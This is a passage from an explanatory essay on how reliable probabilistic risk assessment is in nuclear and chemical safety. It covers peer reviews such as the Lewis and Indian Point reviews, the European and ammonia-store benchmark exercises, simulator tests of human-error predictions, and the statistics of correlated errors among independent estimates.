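The other mistake concerned a serious fire in 1975 at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. Four valves that relieved pressure in the reactor failed after five and a half hours because the compressed air that worked them ran out. To estimate how likely they had been to fail sooner, the study assumed that failures occur at random at a constant rate, with an average time to failure of five and a half hours. This gives a chance of 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. The group pointed out that by the same reasoning, a car that had just driven 250 miles on a full tank would have about one chance in seven of driving 500 miles on the next.

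The group's main conclusion was that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". Some of the study's choices made the risk look too high, such as giving operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done successfully. Other choices made it look too low, such as an inadequate treatment of common-cause failures. The group had no way to work out which effect was larger.

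Even so, it judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissented in part. He doubted that analysts could use the method to show with high confidence that core melt was much rarer than experience alone could establish.

The NRC accepted the findings in January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Hendrie also sent Congress the agency's instructions to its staff, which allowed them to use the study to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Staff who compared nuclear risk with other risks had to state how uncertain the estimates were and mention much the same difficulty that von Hippel had raised.

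That month, on the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, each side found support for its view in the review. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, said that the claim of proven safety had been "demolished". John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, expected wider use of the methods to show that nuclear power was safer than the alternatives. Lewis said that his review meant only that "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were", not that nuclear power was less safe than people had thought.

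Another review did estimate whether the study had overstated or understated the risk. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, EPRI agreed with the Lewis group on most issues, including that the error bounds were too narrow, by a factor that EPRI put at 13. If this factor applies to the ratio between the top and bottom of the range, a range that spanned a factor of 10 should have spanned a factor of 130. But EPRI concluded that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4.

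EPRI works for the utilities, which would have liked that answer, but this doesn't make it wrong. The disagreement reflects a general feature of peer review. A reviewer can show that a model is overconfident just by showing that its inputs are less certain than its authors claimed, but showing that its result is too high or too low takes a better estimate, which is hard to produce without outcome data.

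### Three Mile Island and the reviews that followed

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A routine disturbance had led to a small loss of coolant through a stuck valve, and operators who misread the situation made it worse. The Reactor Safety Study had listed routine disturbances, small coolant losses and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this.

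According to *Response to Specific Questions on the Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1983), by Congress's auditor, GAO, several groups that investigated the accident recommended more use of PRA. The accident therefore improved the study's standing as a guide to what can go wrong, but it did not restore confidence in the overall risk figure.

Plant owners soon produced PRAs of their own. One of the most ambitious covered two reactors at Indian Point, close to New York City, and the NRC hired Sandia National Laboratories to review it. Sandia's analysts spent six months on the job, and GAO summarised what they found:

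- The study had left out a pipe break that would cut off cooling water to equipment including the safety pumps. Sandia judged this to be the leading contributor to core melt at unit 3.
- Core melt caused by hurricanes at unit 2 was 20 times more frequent than the study had estimated.
- The model included a safety modification that the owners had decided to put off. Without it, core melt following a failure to shut down the nuclear reaction would be about 17 times more frequent at unit 2 and 23 times at unit 3.

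The Indian Point analysts had tried to allow for omissions by adding an "other" category for events nobody had thought of. They gave it a low probability, reasoning that likely events would already have happened and been listed. The pipe break they had left out was more probable than this category allowed for.

NRC staff used Sandia's results to make their own estimates of how often the core would melt:

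| Reactor | Study's mean estimate | Study's 90% upper bound | NRC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 | Once in 2,100 years | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Unit 3 | Once in 5,300 years | Once in 1,800 years | Once in 1,500 years |

For unit 3, the NRC's estimate lay outside the study's bound. The staff did not consider the difference significant, because they thought the bounds should have been much wider. They may have been right, but wider bounds make it harder for any review to show that an estimate is wrong. The reviewers' figures were also estimates, and GAO did not test them.

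Even this review had gaps. Sandia assumed that the study described the plant's pipes and instruments correctly. One of its analysts found it "difficult to impossible" to evaluate some human error probabilities because the study did not explain them. Other consultants could not check every detail of the fire analysis without redoing it.

In April 1989, the NRC published a draft of NUREG-1150, a study of five plants that succeeded the Reactor Safety Study, and this time it arranged a formal review. *Special committee review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's severe accident risks report* came from a committee appointed that June to judge the study's methods, data, analysis and conclusions. Its members came from institutions that included MIT, Argonne National Laboratory, the Swedish nuclear inspectorate and a German reactor safety institute. The review was a clear improvement on the open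 call for comments in 1974 because it had named reviewers and a defined task, though the office that published the study also chose the reviewers.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The NRC came closest to measuring this in 2004 and 2005, in a trial at five American plants reported in Tschiltz (2005), *Results of the Regulatory Guide (RG) 1.200 Implementation Pilot Program*. A team of NRC staff and contractors spent a week at each plant and graded its PRA against every supporting requirement, without looking at the results of earlier reviews. The team then compared its grades with the owner's. It found "only a few" problems that the owners had not already identified, and the NRC concluded that peer review was an effective and efficient way to find weaknesses.

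This is encouraging but limited evidence. At four of the five plants, the NRC compared its results with the owner's self-assessment, which built on an earlier peer review. It compared its grades directly with those of peer reviewers only at San Onofre in California. Both sides also used the same standard, which some members of the NRC's team had helped to develop. The team was therefore likely to look for the same problems as the industry's reviewers and to overlook the same ones.

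Tschiltz also lists more than forty requirements that most of the plants did not meet or that different reviewers graded inconsistently. Owners may have known about many of these problems, but earlier reviewers had missed some of them. At every site with more than one reactor, the PRA left out at least one event that could affect several reactors at once. For three sites, the NRC's team could not tell whether or how the model covered such events, although earlier reviewers had marked the requirement as met. None of the five PRAs identified its key sources of model uncertainty. The analysts had also made at most a cursory search for maintenance practices that could disable several backup systems together.

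The memo does not give the total number of errors, so "only a few" cannot be turned into a catch rate. Two separate reviews of the same model could provide an estimate if the reviewers counted the errors they found. Suppose one team finds 40 errors and another finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The first team caught 24 of the second team's 30, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all the errors, there are 40/0.8 = 50 in total. Together the teams have found 46, so about 4 remain.

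The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that every error is equally easy for both teams to find. Suppose the model contains another 10 errors that both teams miss because they rest on shared beliefs. The calculation will still give 80%, but the first team's true catch rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, and 14 errors would remain instead of 4. Estimates of this kind therefore tend to overstate the catch rate of reviewers who think alike.

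A more direct test is to plant known errors in a model and count how many the reviewers find. A later section describes such a test from AI risk assessment. This method measures only how well reviewers find the kinds of error that the organisers think to plant. The reviews described here include examples of errors caught and missed, but no detection rate for planted errors or for errors discovered later. The count of 34 deficiencies out of 45 in the Reactor Safety Study is not a detection rate, because it covers known errors that the authors failed to correct.

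### Assumptions that reviewers share with the analysts

The examples suggest that reviewers are good at finding wrong arithmetic, misused statistics, numbers without a source, and models that do not match the plant. They are also good at noticing overconfidence, which they found in the Reactor Safety Study and the Indian Point study. They can find a missing event when other PRAs or ordinary engineering knowledge suggest that it belongs in the model.

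Reviewers are less likely to question something that the whole profession takes for granted. According to NEI, they compare what they see with "an existing set of expectations for a PRA" and investigate when something is unexpected or missing. If every PRA they have worked on leaves out the same thing, its absence will look normal. Lewis and colleagues wrote that criticism and response ensure only that work meets the "normal quality standards current in the trade", not that it is right.

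The Reactor Safety Study's results, for example, depended heavily on its estimates of how often operators make mistakes, and the Lewis group was surprised that so few of the original reviewers had commented on them. No one in the group was an expert on human error. The specialists it consulted thought the estimates were well done, but the group acknowledged that no substantive review had taken place.

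Sabotage was different because people knew it was missing. GAO reported that no PRA up to 1983 had included it, and the NRC held that nobody could estimate its likelihood. Opponents of the Indian Point plant objected that a reactor so close to New York might be an attractive target, but the published risk figures still excluded sabotage.

Reviewers sometimes successfully challenge a common assumption. The Reactor Safety Study had concluded that fires and earthquakes added very little to the risk. The Lewis group studied the comments on this conclusion and was not convinced by it. The group had the benefit of the Browns Ferry fire, which had already shown how dangerous a fire at a nuclear plant could be. A few years later, the Indian Point study attributed 43% of the core melt frequency at unit 2 to fires and 30% to earthquakes. Those percentages were very uncertain, but they suggest that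 the group was right to doubt the earlier conclusion.

### Are reviewers from other utilities independent?

Critics can object that the industry is reviewing itself. Many reviewers work for utilities with similar reactors, and may later have their own PRAs reviewed by people from the plant they are visiting. They also benefit if the NRC trusts peer reviews, since NEI lists faster regulatory approval among the aims of the process. The rules have not always prevented potential conflicts of interest. At one or more of the five plants in the NRC's trial, Tschiltz found that some peer reviewers had worked for the owner before or after the review, or came from an organisation that had. The owner replied that nobody had reviewed their own work, but the NRC still saw a potential conflict that the owner should have avoided.

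The same issue came up in 2014, when the industry wanted to let owners close findings themselves. Industry commenters argued that an employee who had not worked on the PRA could be independent. NRC staff answered that internal barriers help but cannot make such a reviewer fully independent, because companies that own several plants tend to use the same methods at all of them. A reviewer who rejects a method at one plant may create work at their own plant. This reasoning also applies, less strongly, to reviewers from a different company that uses the same methods.

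The main reply is that outsiders do not know enough. A PRA runs to thousands of pages about one particular plant, and people who operate similar plants know where to look for problems. Two cases give this some support. The groups opposing Indian Point told GAO that they lacked the resources for a full analysis of their own, so they planned to point out a few specific flaws. The Lewis group was independent of the study it reviewed, but its lack of expertise in human error limited what it could check.

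But the Indian Point case also shows that outsiders can get to know a plant if they have enough time. Sandia did not own or operate the reactors, yet in six months its analysts found an accident missing from the risk assessment and a plant modification that existed only in the model. In a standard peer review, five or six people spend a week on site, plus about a week preparing under the 2012 guidelines, or roughly twelve person-weeks at most. The comparison is not quite fair, because early PRAs probably contained more mistakes to find, and people remember the reviews that found serious problems.

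Utility engineers' knowledge of the plant justifies including them on the team, but not letting the owner help choose them. It also doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions, because engineers from similar plants are the most likely to have learned the same methods. The NRC could keep these engineers for their expertise and add reviewers it selects and pays itself, as it did at Indian Point.

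## Comparing independent analyses of the same system

A peer reviewer starts from someone else's model, which makes it easy to accept its structure. In a comparison exercise, each team has to build its own model.

In most exercises, the organisers can only compare the teams' answers with each other, which tests reliability. In a few, they also measure what the teams were trying to predict, so they can test validity too. Boring, Forester and colleagues call the first kind of comparison "method-to-method" and the second "method-to-data" in *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study*. Nobody can measure a core damage frequency, so the method-to-data comparisons described here cover only one part of a PRA, the estimates of human error.

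### The European exercises of the 1980s

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a series of exercises comparing reliability methods. It wanted to assess the state of the art and its uncertainties, and eventually to agree on common procedures, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four exercises, on system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and accident sequences. In the exercise on common-cause failures, ten teams analysed a backup water supply at Grohnde, a German reactor.

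In the exercise on systems, teams gave an error range as well as a best estimate. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report that these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. Suppose one team estimates that a system fails 1 time in 10,000, with a range from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,000, and another estimates 1 in 100, with a range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30. The ranges do not overlap, so at least one of them misses the true value, but a reader who saw only one of the reports could not know this. The teams' ranges were probably so narrow because, like those in most PRAs, they covered parameter uncertainty but not model uncertainty.

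The exercise on human error went furthest in tracing where disagreement comes from. Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, counted fifteen teams from eleven countries. According to Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, the teams estimated how likely staff at a German plant were to make mistakes during routine tests. The organisers removed one source of disagreement at a time:

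1. At first, each team used its own methods and assumptions. The teams broke the work into steps so differently that the organisers could hardly compare the results.
2. The organisers then fixed the assumptions, limited the analysis to two kinds of mistake, and told everyone to use mainly the same two methods. The estimates were still widely spread.
3. Finally, they supplied the complete analysis of a single mistake, failing to notice that a valve had not closed, and asked the teams only for its probability. The spread narrowed, but considerable differences remained.

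Part of the remaining disagreement came from how teams used THERP, a handbook method with tables of error probabilities for basic actions. Some teams looked up different tables, and others chose different rows of the same table. Even with the modelling differences removed, the estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude.

The teams also analysed an accident much like the lost-grid example. The plant lost its outside power, and staff had forty minutes before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level. This time the organisers let the teams choose their methods, and the teams again differed considerably in how they broke down the task and in the probabilities they calculated.

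The second method, SLIM, starts from ratings of the conditions that affect performance and uses reference values to convert them into a probability. Its results overlapped strongly with those of THERP, but partly because some teams had taken their reference values from THERP. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for either method.

Boring and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the exercise. The organisers compared best estimates without error ranges, so some of the answers may have been compatible. They also had no record of real performance to compare with the estimates, so they could show that the methods were unreliable but not which team was closest to the truth.

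### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Chemical engineers estimate risk in much the same way as nuclear engineers, and the Joint Research Centre extended its exercises to them. Eleven teams analysed an ammonia plant and reached quite different results, partly because some calculated failure rates with fault trees and others took them from historical records. The centre then organised a second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, with Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. It ran from May 1998 to April 2001.

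Seven teams took part, including a British regulator, an Italian university and several research institutes and consultancies. They analysed a real ammonia store with a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, pipelines, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents and could join one site visit. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The seventh counted the independent failures, or "barriers", between normal operation and the accident.

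The largest disagreement was about the arm that connects a truck to the plant during unloading. One team estimated that this arm would break or disconnect 1.5 times in 10 million years, and another estimated 3.7 times in 1,000 years, which is about 25,000 times as often.

After the first round, the organisers asked everyone to recalculate with some shared assumptions. The table shows both rounds for five of the eleven accidents.

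| Accident | First estimates, per year | Highest ÷ lowest | Recalculated, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 600 |
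| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 |

For pipes, much of the spread had a mundane cause. To estimate how often a pipe breaks, analysts usually multiply a failure rate per metre by the pipe's length. For the pipeline that feeds the store, two of the teams calculated:

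50 m × (1.0 × 10⁻⁷) = 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ a year

966 m × (9.85 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year

The two teams' failure rates were almost identical, but one team's answer was nineteen times the other's because they had considered different lengths of pipe. Teams also made different assumptions about how much of the year each pipe was in use. One team assumed the 10-inch pipe in the table carried ammonia for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it did so all year, which is 438 times as long.

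The teams also used different data sources, or different numbers from the same source. For a rupture of the refrigerated tank, two teams took figures from the same source, but the figures differed by a factor of fifty. One team had classed the tank as having a protective outer shell, and the other as having full containment.

For the second round, the organisers fixed the length of every pipe at 10 metres and set the hours in use and the number of deliveries. The estimates for pipes moved much closer together. This was a real improvement, because anyone at a plant can find out how long a pipe is, and uncertainty about it isn't a limit of risk analysis. Lauridsen and colleagues partly blame the exercise for the misunderstandings about the site, since the teams had little contact with the plant's staff.

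But common assumptions barely narrowed the spread of estimates for the truck arm. Most of the remaining spread came from one team, which had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team had to guess the other three, and its guesses dominated the result. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times.

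Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic. They may be right, but the exercise cannot show that they are. A truck driving off with the arm attached is a plausible accident, and a team that considers more causes should get a higher estimate. When one team's estimate is far from the others, the organisers of a comparison cannot tell from the numbers alone whether that team made a mistake or thought of a cause the others missed.

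The spread between independent estimates gives a minimum for the largest error. If the highest estimate is R times the lowest, at least one of the two must be wrong by a factor of √R or more. For the recalculated truck arm, the highest estimate was about 14,000 times the lowest, so at least one team was off by a factor of more than a hundred (√14,000 ≈ 118). The spread doesn't give a maximum, because all the teams could be much further from the truth than they are from each other.

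Common assumptions did not always bring the teams' estimates closer either. In Lauridsen and colleagues' figures, the spread for the rupture of a truck's tank grew twentyfold, as one team's estimate rose from 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. They describe the remaining spread as mostly one to two orders of magnitude, with the truck arm as the exception, but by their figures three other accidents also exceeded that range.

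The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would travel, which planners need to know as well as how often accidents would happen. Estimates of how much ammonia from a burst ship's tank would evaporate instead of dissolving in the water ranged from 8% to 60%. In the worst weather for this accident, estimates of how far a lethal concentration would reach ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Each team also mapped the area around the store where a permanent resident would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by an accident there. The average radius of this area was 125 metres according to one team and 1,310 metres according to another. The Netherlands used this level of risk as its limit for existing plants, so the choice of consultant could have decided which houses were too close.

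### Agreement about the order

Despite all this, the six teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed on how to rank the accidents by likelihood. Lauridsen and colleagues report that all six considered the rupture of a truck's tank the least likely, and that four considered a failure of the ship unloading arm the most likely.

The agreement was not quite complete. One team's first estimate for the 10-inch pipe was lower than its estimate for the truck's tank, and after the recalculation two teams no longer ranked the truck's tank last. The teams also used some of the same data. Two gave exactly the same frequency for the ship arm, 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year, because both multiplied eight deliveries by the same published failure rate.

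The seventh team reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It judged that one or two failures were enough to rupture a truck's tank, making this one of the most likely accidents, whereas a break at the ship arm required four. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers ignores how strong each one is. This is a good objection, since one very reliable barrier can protect better than three poor ones. But it means that the agreement among the other six teams depends partly on their common approach, and the exercise included no accident records that could show whether their ranking was right.

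The order was also fairly easy to agree on, because all six teams put the ship arm's frequency at least 300 times above that of the truck's tank. With a gap that wide, teams can make large errors and still put the two accidents in the same order. They are much less likely to agree on the order of accidents with similar frequencies.

### When everyone follows the same rules

If teams disagree because they use different methods, one remedy is to prescribe the method. The Netherlands had official guidelines for chemical risk analysis, known as the coloured books. *Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002) compared five sets of methods and software available there. The participants had instructions to follow the coloured books, and all analysed the same imaginary plant, which handled flammable and toxic substances at a randomly chosen site.

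The results were mostly within a factor of ten of each other, which Ale and colleagues considered a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises. The participants agreed most closely on accidents that the books covered, and differed more where the method was less established. Every participant departed from the guidelines somewhere, because of its software, for practical reasons, or on principle. Ale and colleagues doubted that the authorities would notice these departures. They thought further improvement would be difficult unless the law made the guidelines compulsory.

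On its own, this convergence is weak evidence that the results were accurate. Suppose a guideline gives a tank rupture frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Five teams that follow it will all use that figure, even if tanks really rupture a hundred times as often. Their agreement shows that they followed the guideline. Whether the figure is right depends on how it was chosen, which this kind of exercise does not test.

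There are still good reasons to prescribe a method. A planner who has to treat two factories fairly needs the same accident to get the same number at both, even if that number is somewhat wrong. Prescription also prevents careless mistakes and makes it harder for a company to shop around for a consultant with a favourable method. ARAMIS, the European project that followed ASSURANCE, had similar aims, and *Convergence in risk assessment for SEVESO sites* presents the project's results as a major step towards common practice.

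When analysts choose their own methods, readers can infer from a thousandfold spread between teams' results that the subject is poorly understood. If the teams follow a rulebook instead, the uncertainty remains, but readers can no longer see it by comparing the results. How the teams came to agree therefore matters, because measuring the same pipe removes an error, while copying the same failure rate may give every team the same error.

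### Predictions tested on real operators

Human error is a part of a PRA that researchers can test, because they can put operators in a simulator and count the operators' failures. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) describes the first major simulator test of human reliability analysis (HRA). Thirteen teams produced fourteen analyses predicting how often crews would fail at fifteen actions during simulated accidents. Fourteen crews of licensed operators then faced those accidents at a research simulator in Halden, Norway.

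The organisers ran the study blind. The crews did not know what accidents to expect, the simulator staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they learned how the crews had done. Nobody could adjust a prediction, or the definition of a failure, to make the predictions match the crews' performance.

The accidents were of two types, each with a simple and a difficult version. In one type, a tube breaks inside a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. Radioactive water leaks through the break, and the crew has to find and isolate the damaged generator. In the difficult version, a steam pipe also breaks and the radiation readings that would normally identify the generator are missing. In the other type, the steam generators lose their water supply. Before the generators dry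 out, the crew should start "bleed and feed", which means releasing hot water from the reactor's cooling system and pumping in cold. In the difficult version, two of the three water-level gauges give false readings, so the written procedure's condition for starting bleed and feed would never be met.

| Action | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Notice a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 7 of 7 |
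| Start bleed and feed in time, with false gauge readings | 7 of 10 |
| Isolate the damaged steam generator in time, without radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Isolate it in time, with radiation readings | 1 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed in time, with correct gauge readings | 0 of 10 |

Failure here usually meant missing a deadline. All fourteen crews eventually isolated the damaged generator, and the seven that started bleed and feed late still did so before the core would have been damaged. Success could also be misleading, because two of the three crews that succeeded despite the false gauges did so by accident. They had raised the reactor's pressure, which triggered a different rule for starting bleed and feed.

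The predictions varied a lot. Even after the organisers set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each action, the rest spanned up to two orders of magnitude for the broken tube and about one for the lost water supply. Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest actions. The clearest case is a team that gave a probability of 0.025 for failing to notice the leaking valve, which all seven crews failed to do. If 0.025 had been right and the crews had failed independently, the chance of seven failures would have been

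0.025⁷ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹²

Seven crews were enough to reject the prediction, despite the small sample. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, seven failures in seven attempts imply a failure probability of at least 65%, with 95% confidence.

The procedure led the crews on to the next step before the signs of a leak became clear. The team had not anticipated this because it assumed that crews would have no further trouble understanding the situation once they were following the correct procedure. Other teams described the crews' difficulties correctly but assigned probabilities that did not reflect those descriptions. Methods that involved working out the different ways a crew might fail often produced realistic accounts of what happened without producing better probabilities.

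Some teams that underestimated one failure probability overestimated another. The team that gave 0.025 used ASEP, a simplified method that its developer expected to give cautiously high estimates. For another action, starting bleed and feed late but before core damage, the team predicted a failure probability of 0.312, but none of the seven crews failed. The NRC concluded that no method in the study gave estimates that were consistently too high or too low. This matters because regulators often assume that a particular method gives cautious estimates, and use it to decide which human errors an analyst can safely ignore.

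Many teams also put the actions in the wrong order of difficulty, especially for the broken tube. Some gave similar probabilities to very easy and very hard actions. For the lost water supply, the teams correctly predicted that the version with false gauges would be harder. But they tended to rate a crew's second chance to start bleed and feed as harder than its first, because of a common rule that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. In the simulator, the second chance was easier because the crews had another 25 minutes and the false gauges now showed flat lines, which were easier to recognise as faults.

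The teams' predictions were somewhat better taken together than individually. For the four hardest actions after a broken tube, the overall range of predictions tracked the measured difficulty, even though many individual teams got the order wrong. This is some evidence for asking several teams instead of one, but the predictions taken together were still too optimistic about the two hardest actions.

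The study is a limited test of PRA. The organisers made some accidents unusually hard so that crews would produce enough failures to count, the crews were smaller than normal, and they used on-screen controls that differed from those at their own plant. The study also provides little evidence about rare errors. If none of fourteen crews fails, the NRC's 90% range for the failure probability runs from about 0.01% to 13%, so two predictions could differ a thousandfold and both be compatible with that result.

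An earlier test used records of real errors and gave more favourable results. Boring and colleagues report that Kirwan, a specialist in human reliability, gave thirty analysts descriptions of thirty human errors, almost all with rates known from plants or simulators. Ten analysts used each of three methods, and on average 72% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. This is better than guesswork, but the range is wide. For a true rate of 1 in 100, it runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The errors were also mostly of the kind people make in maintenance, not in diagnosing an unfamiliar accident, where the teams in the Halden study had the most trouble.

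### Different analysts, same method

With one exception, only one team used each method in the Halden study, so when a prediction was wrong, the organisers could not easily tell whether the method or the team was at fault. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up at an American plant's training simulator that addressed this by having two teams use each of four methods. A ninth team used a mixture of methods. The teams could visit the plant, interview its trainers and watch a crew in training, as analysts normally would.

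For most actions, two teams using the same method gave probabilities within about a factor of ten of each other. The differences came largely from decisions the method left open. Analysts had to choose which steps of a procedure to include when estimating how long a task would take, how severely to rate conditions such as stress, and whether to assume that a crew would notice and correct its own mistake. When a method did not cover something they considered important, some analysts adapted it to account for that factor. Better instructions could reduce this variation but, as with the coloured books, would not necessarily make the estimates more accurate.

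Only four crews took part, so the measurements were rougher than at Halden. All four failed the hardest action, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two that the organisers measured. Most teams ranked the actions correctly, apart from some confusion between the two hardest. Many again underestimated the difficulty of the hardest one. All the teams identified the easiest action, but they disagreed widely about how likely a crew was to fail at it.

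The teams did better than those at Halden in some respects, and Liao and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some analysts had taken part in the earlier study and may have learned from it. The teams also had better access to the plant, and may have found American crews easier to predict. If the first explanation is right, analysts improve when they find out how their predictions turned out, but people who estimate the frequency of core damage almost never find out. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) found significant agreement between the two studies about the strengths and weaknesses of the methods.

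### Rankings and absolute numbers

People often defend risk models by saying that their rankings deserve more trust than their totals. The ammonia exercise gives this some support, because teams whose estimates differed by factors of thousands still put most of the same accidents near the top and bottom. But this shows only that the rankings varied less between teams than the numbers did. The simulator studies tested whether the rankings were correct, with mixed results. Most teams in the American study correctly ranked four actions of very different difficulty, while many at Halden misranked a longer list.

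The lost-grid example shows when the difference matters. The analysts assumed that operators would fail to restore power in time 1 time in 50. Suppose that they would really fail half the time, like the crews that had to find a damaged steam generator without radiation readings. The sequence in which the generators fail then has a frequency of

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year

instead of 1 × 10⁻⁵. It was already the more likely of the two routes to core damage, so the ranking stays the same, and an owner who asks what to improve first still gets the right answer. But the core damage frequency is seventeen times the published figure. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would have approved a plant that exceeds it.

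An error in the other direction could also change the ranking. If the operators failed only 1 time in 500, failed pumps would become the more likely route, and the owner would be improving the wrong equipment. The ranking of two items is reliable only when the gap between them is larger than the errors in both estimates. The European exercises suggest those errors are often larger than the analysts' own uncertainty ranges indicate.

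## When agreement is evidence: independence and shared error

When several teams arrive at the same core damage frequency, the value of their agreement depends on whether their errors are independent.

Two estimates have independent errors if knowing how wrong one is doesn't help you predict how wrong the other is. In probability theory, events A and B are independent when P(A | B) = P(A), meaning that B's occurrence doesn't change the probability of A. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, apply this definition to estimates. If someone who already knows the true value could predict one estimate better after hearing the other, the errors are not independent. The person has to know the true value because good estimates of the same quantity should resemble each other, and agreement is less valuable only when the errors resemble each other too.

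People also call teams independent when they have different employers and do not confer, or when they use different methods. Both make independent errors more likely, but neither guarantees them. The participants in the Dutch exercise worked separately but used the same failure rates, from the coloured books. Conversely, two colleagues who use the same method on different samples of generators can make independent sampling errors.

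### How much an extra estimate is worth

Suppose n estimates are equally uncertain, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding estimates shrinks the second term in the bracket but leaves the first one, r, untouched. If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of estimates, which is the number of independent estimates that would be equally precise:

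n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten models with r = 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. However many models are added, the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

| Correlation of errors | 2 estimates | 10 estimates | 100 estimates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the loss of precision can be very large.

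The errors of two analysts who share data can easily have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose each analyst uses records from twenty similar plants to estimate how often generators fail to start, and ten of the plants are in both samples. Half of each analyst's evidence is shared, so the correlation between their errors is 10/20 = 0.5. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied this kind of dependence, which arises even when neither analyst copies the other's answer.

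Risk estimates are usually wrong by a factor rather than a fixed amount, so it makes sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. Suppose each team is typically wrong by a factor of ten. If ten teams' errors were independent, the average of their estimates on the log scale would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2. With r = 0.5, it would be wrong by a factor of about 5.5, and adding more teams could not reduce that below about 5.1.

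The spread of the teams' answers is not enough to estimate r, the correlation between their errors. An error that every team shares moves all the answers together, so the variance among the answers is, on average, σ²(1 − r). With r = 0.9, teams that are typically wrong by a factor of ten will differ from their average by a factor of only about 2. Teams with independent errors that are typically wrong by a factor of 2 would produce the same spread, even though their typical error is five times smaller.

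### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers have tested independence directly. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the computer follows the majority if the outputs differ. This would greatly improve reliability if the programs failed independently, because two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would fail together only once in a million.

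Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million further inputs and compared their outputs with those of a separate program that had already undergone several million tests.

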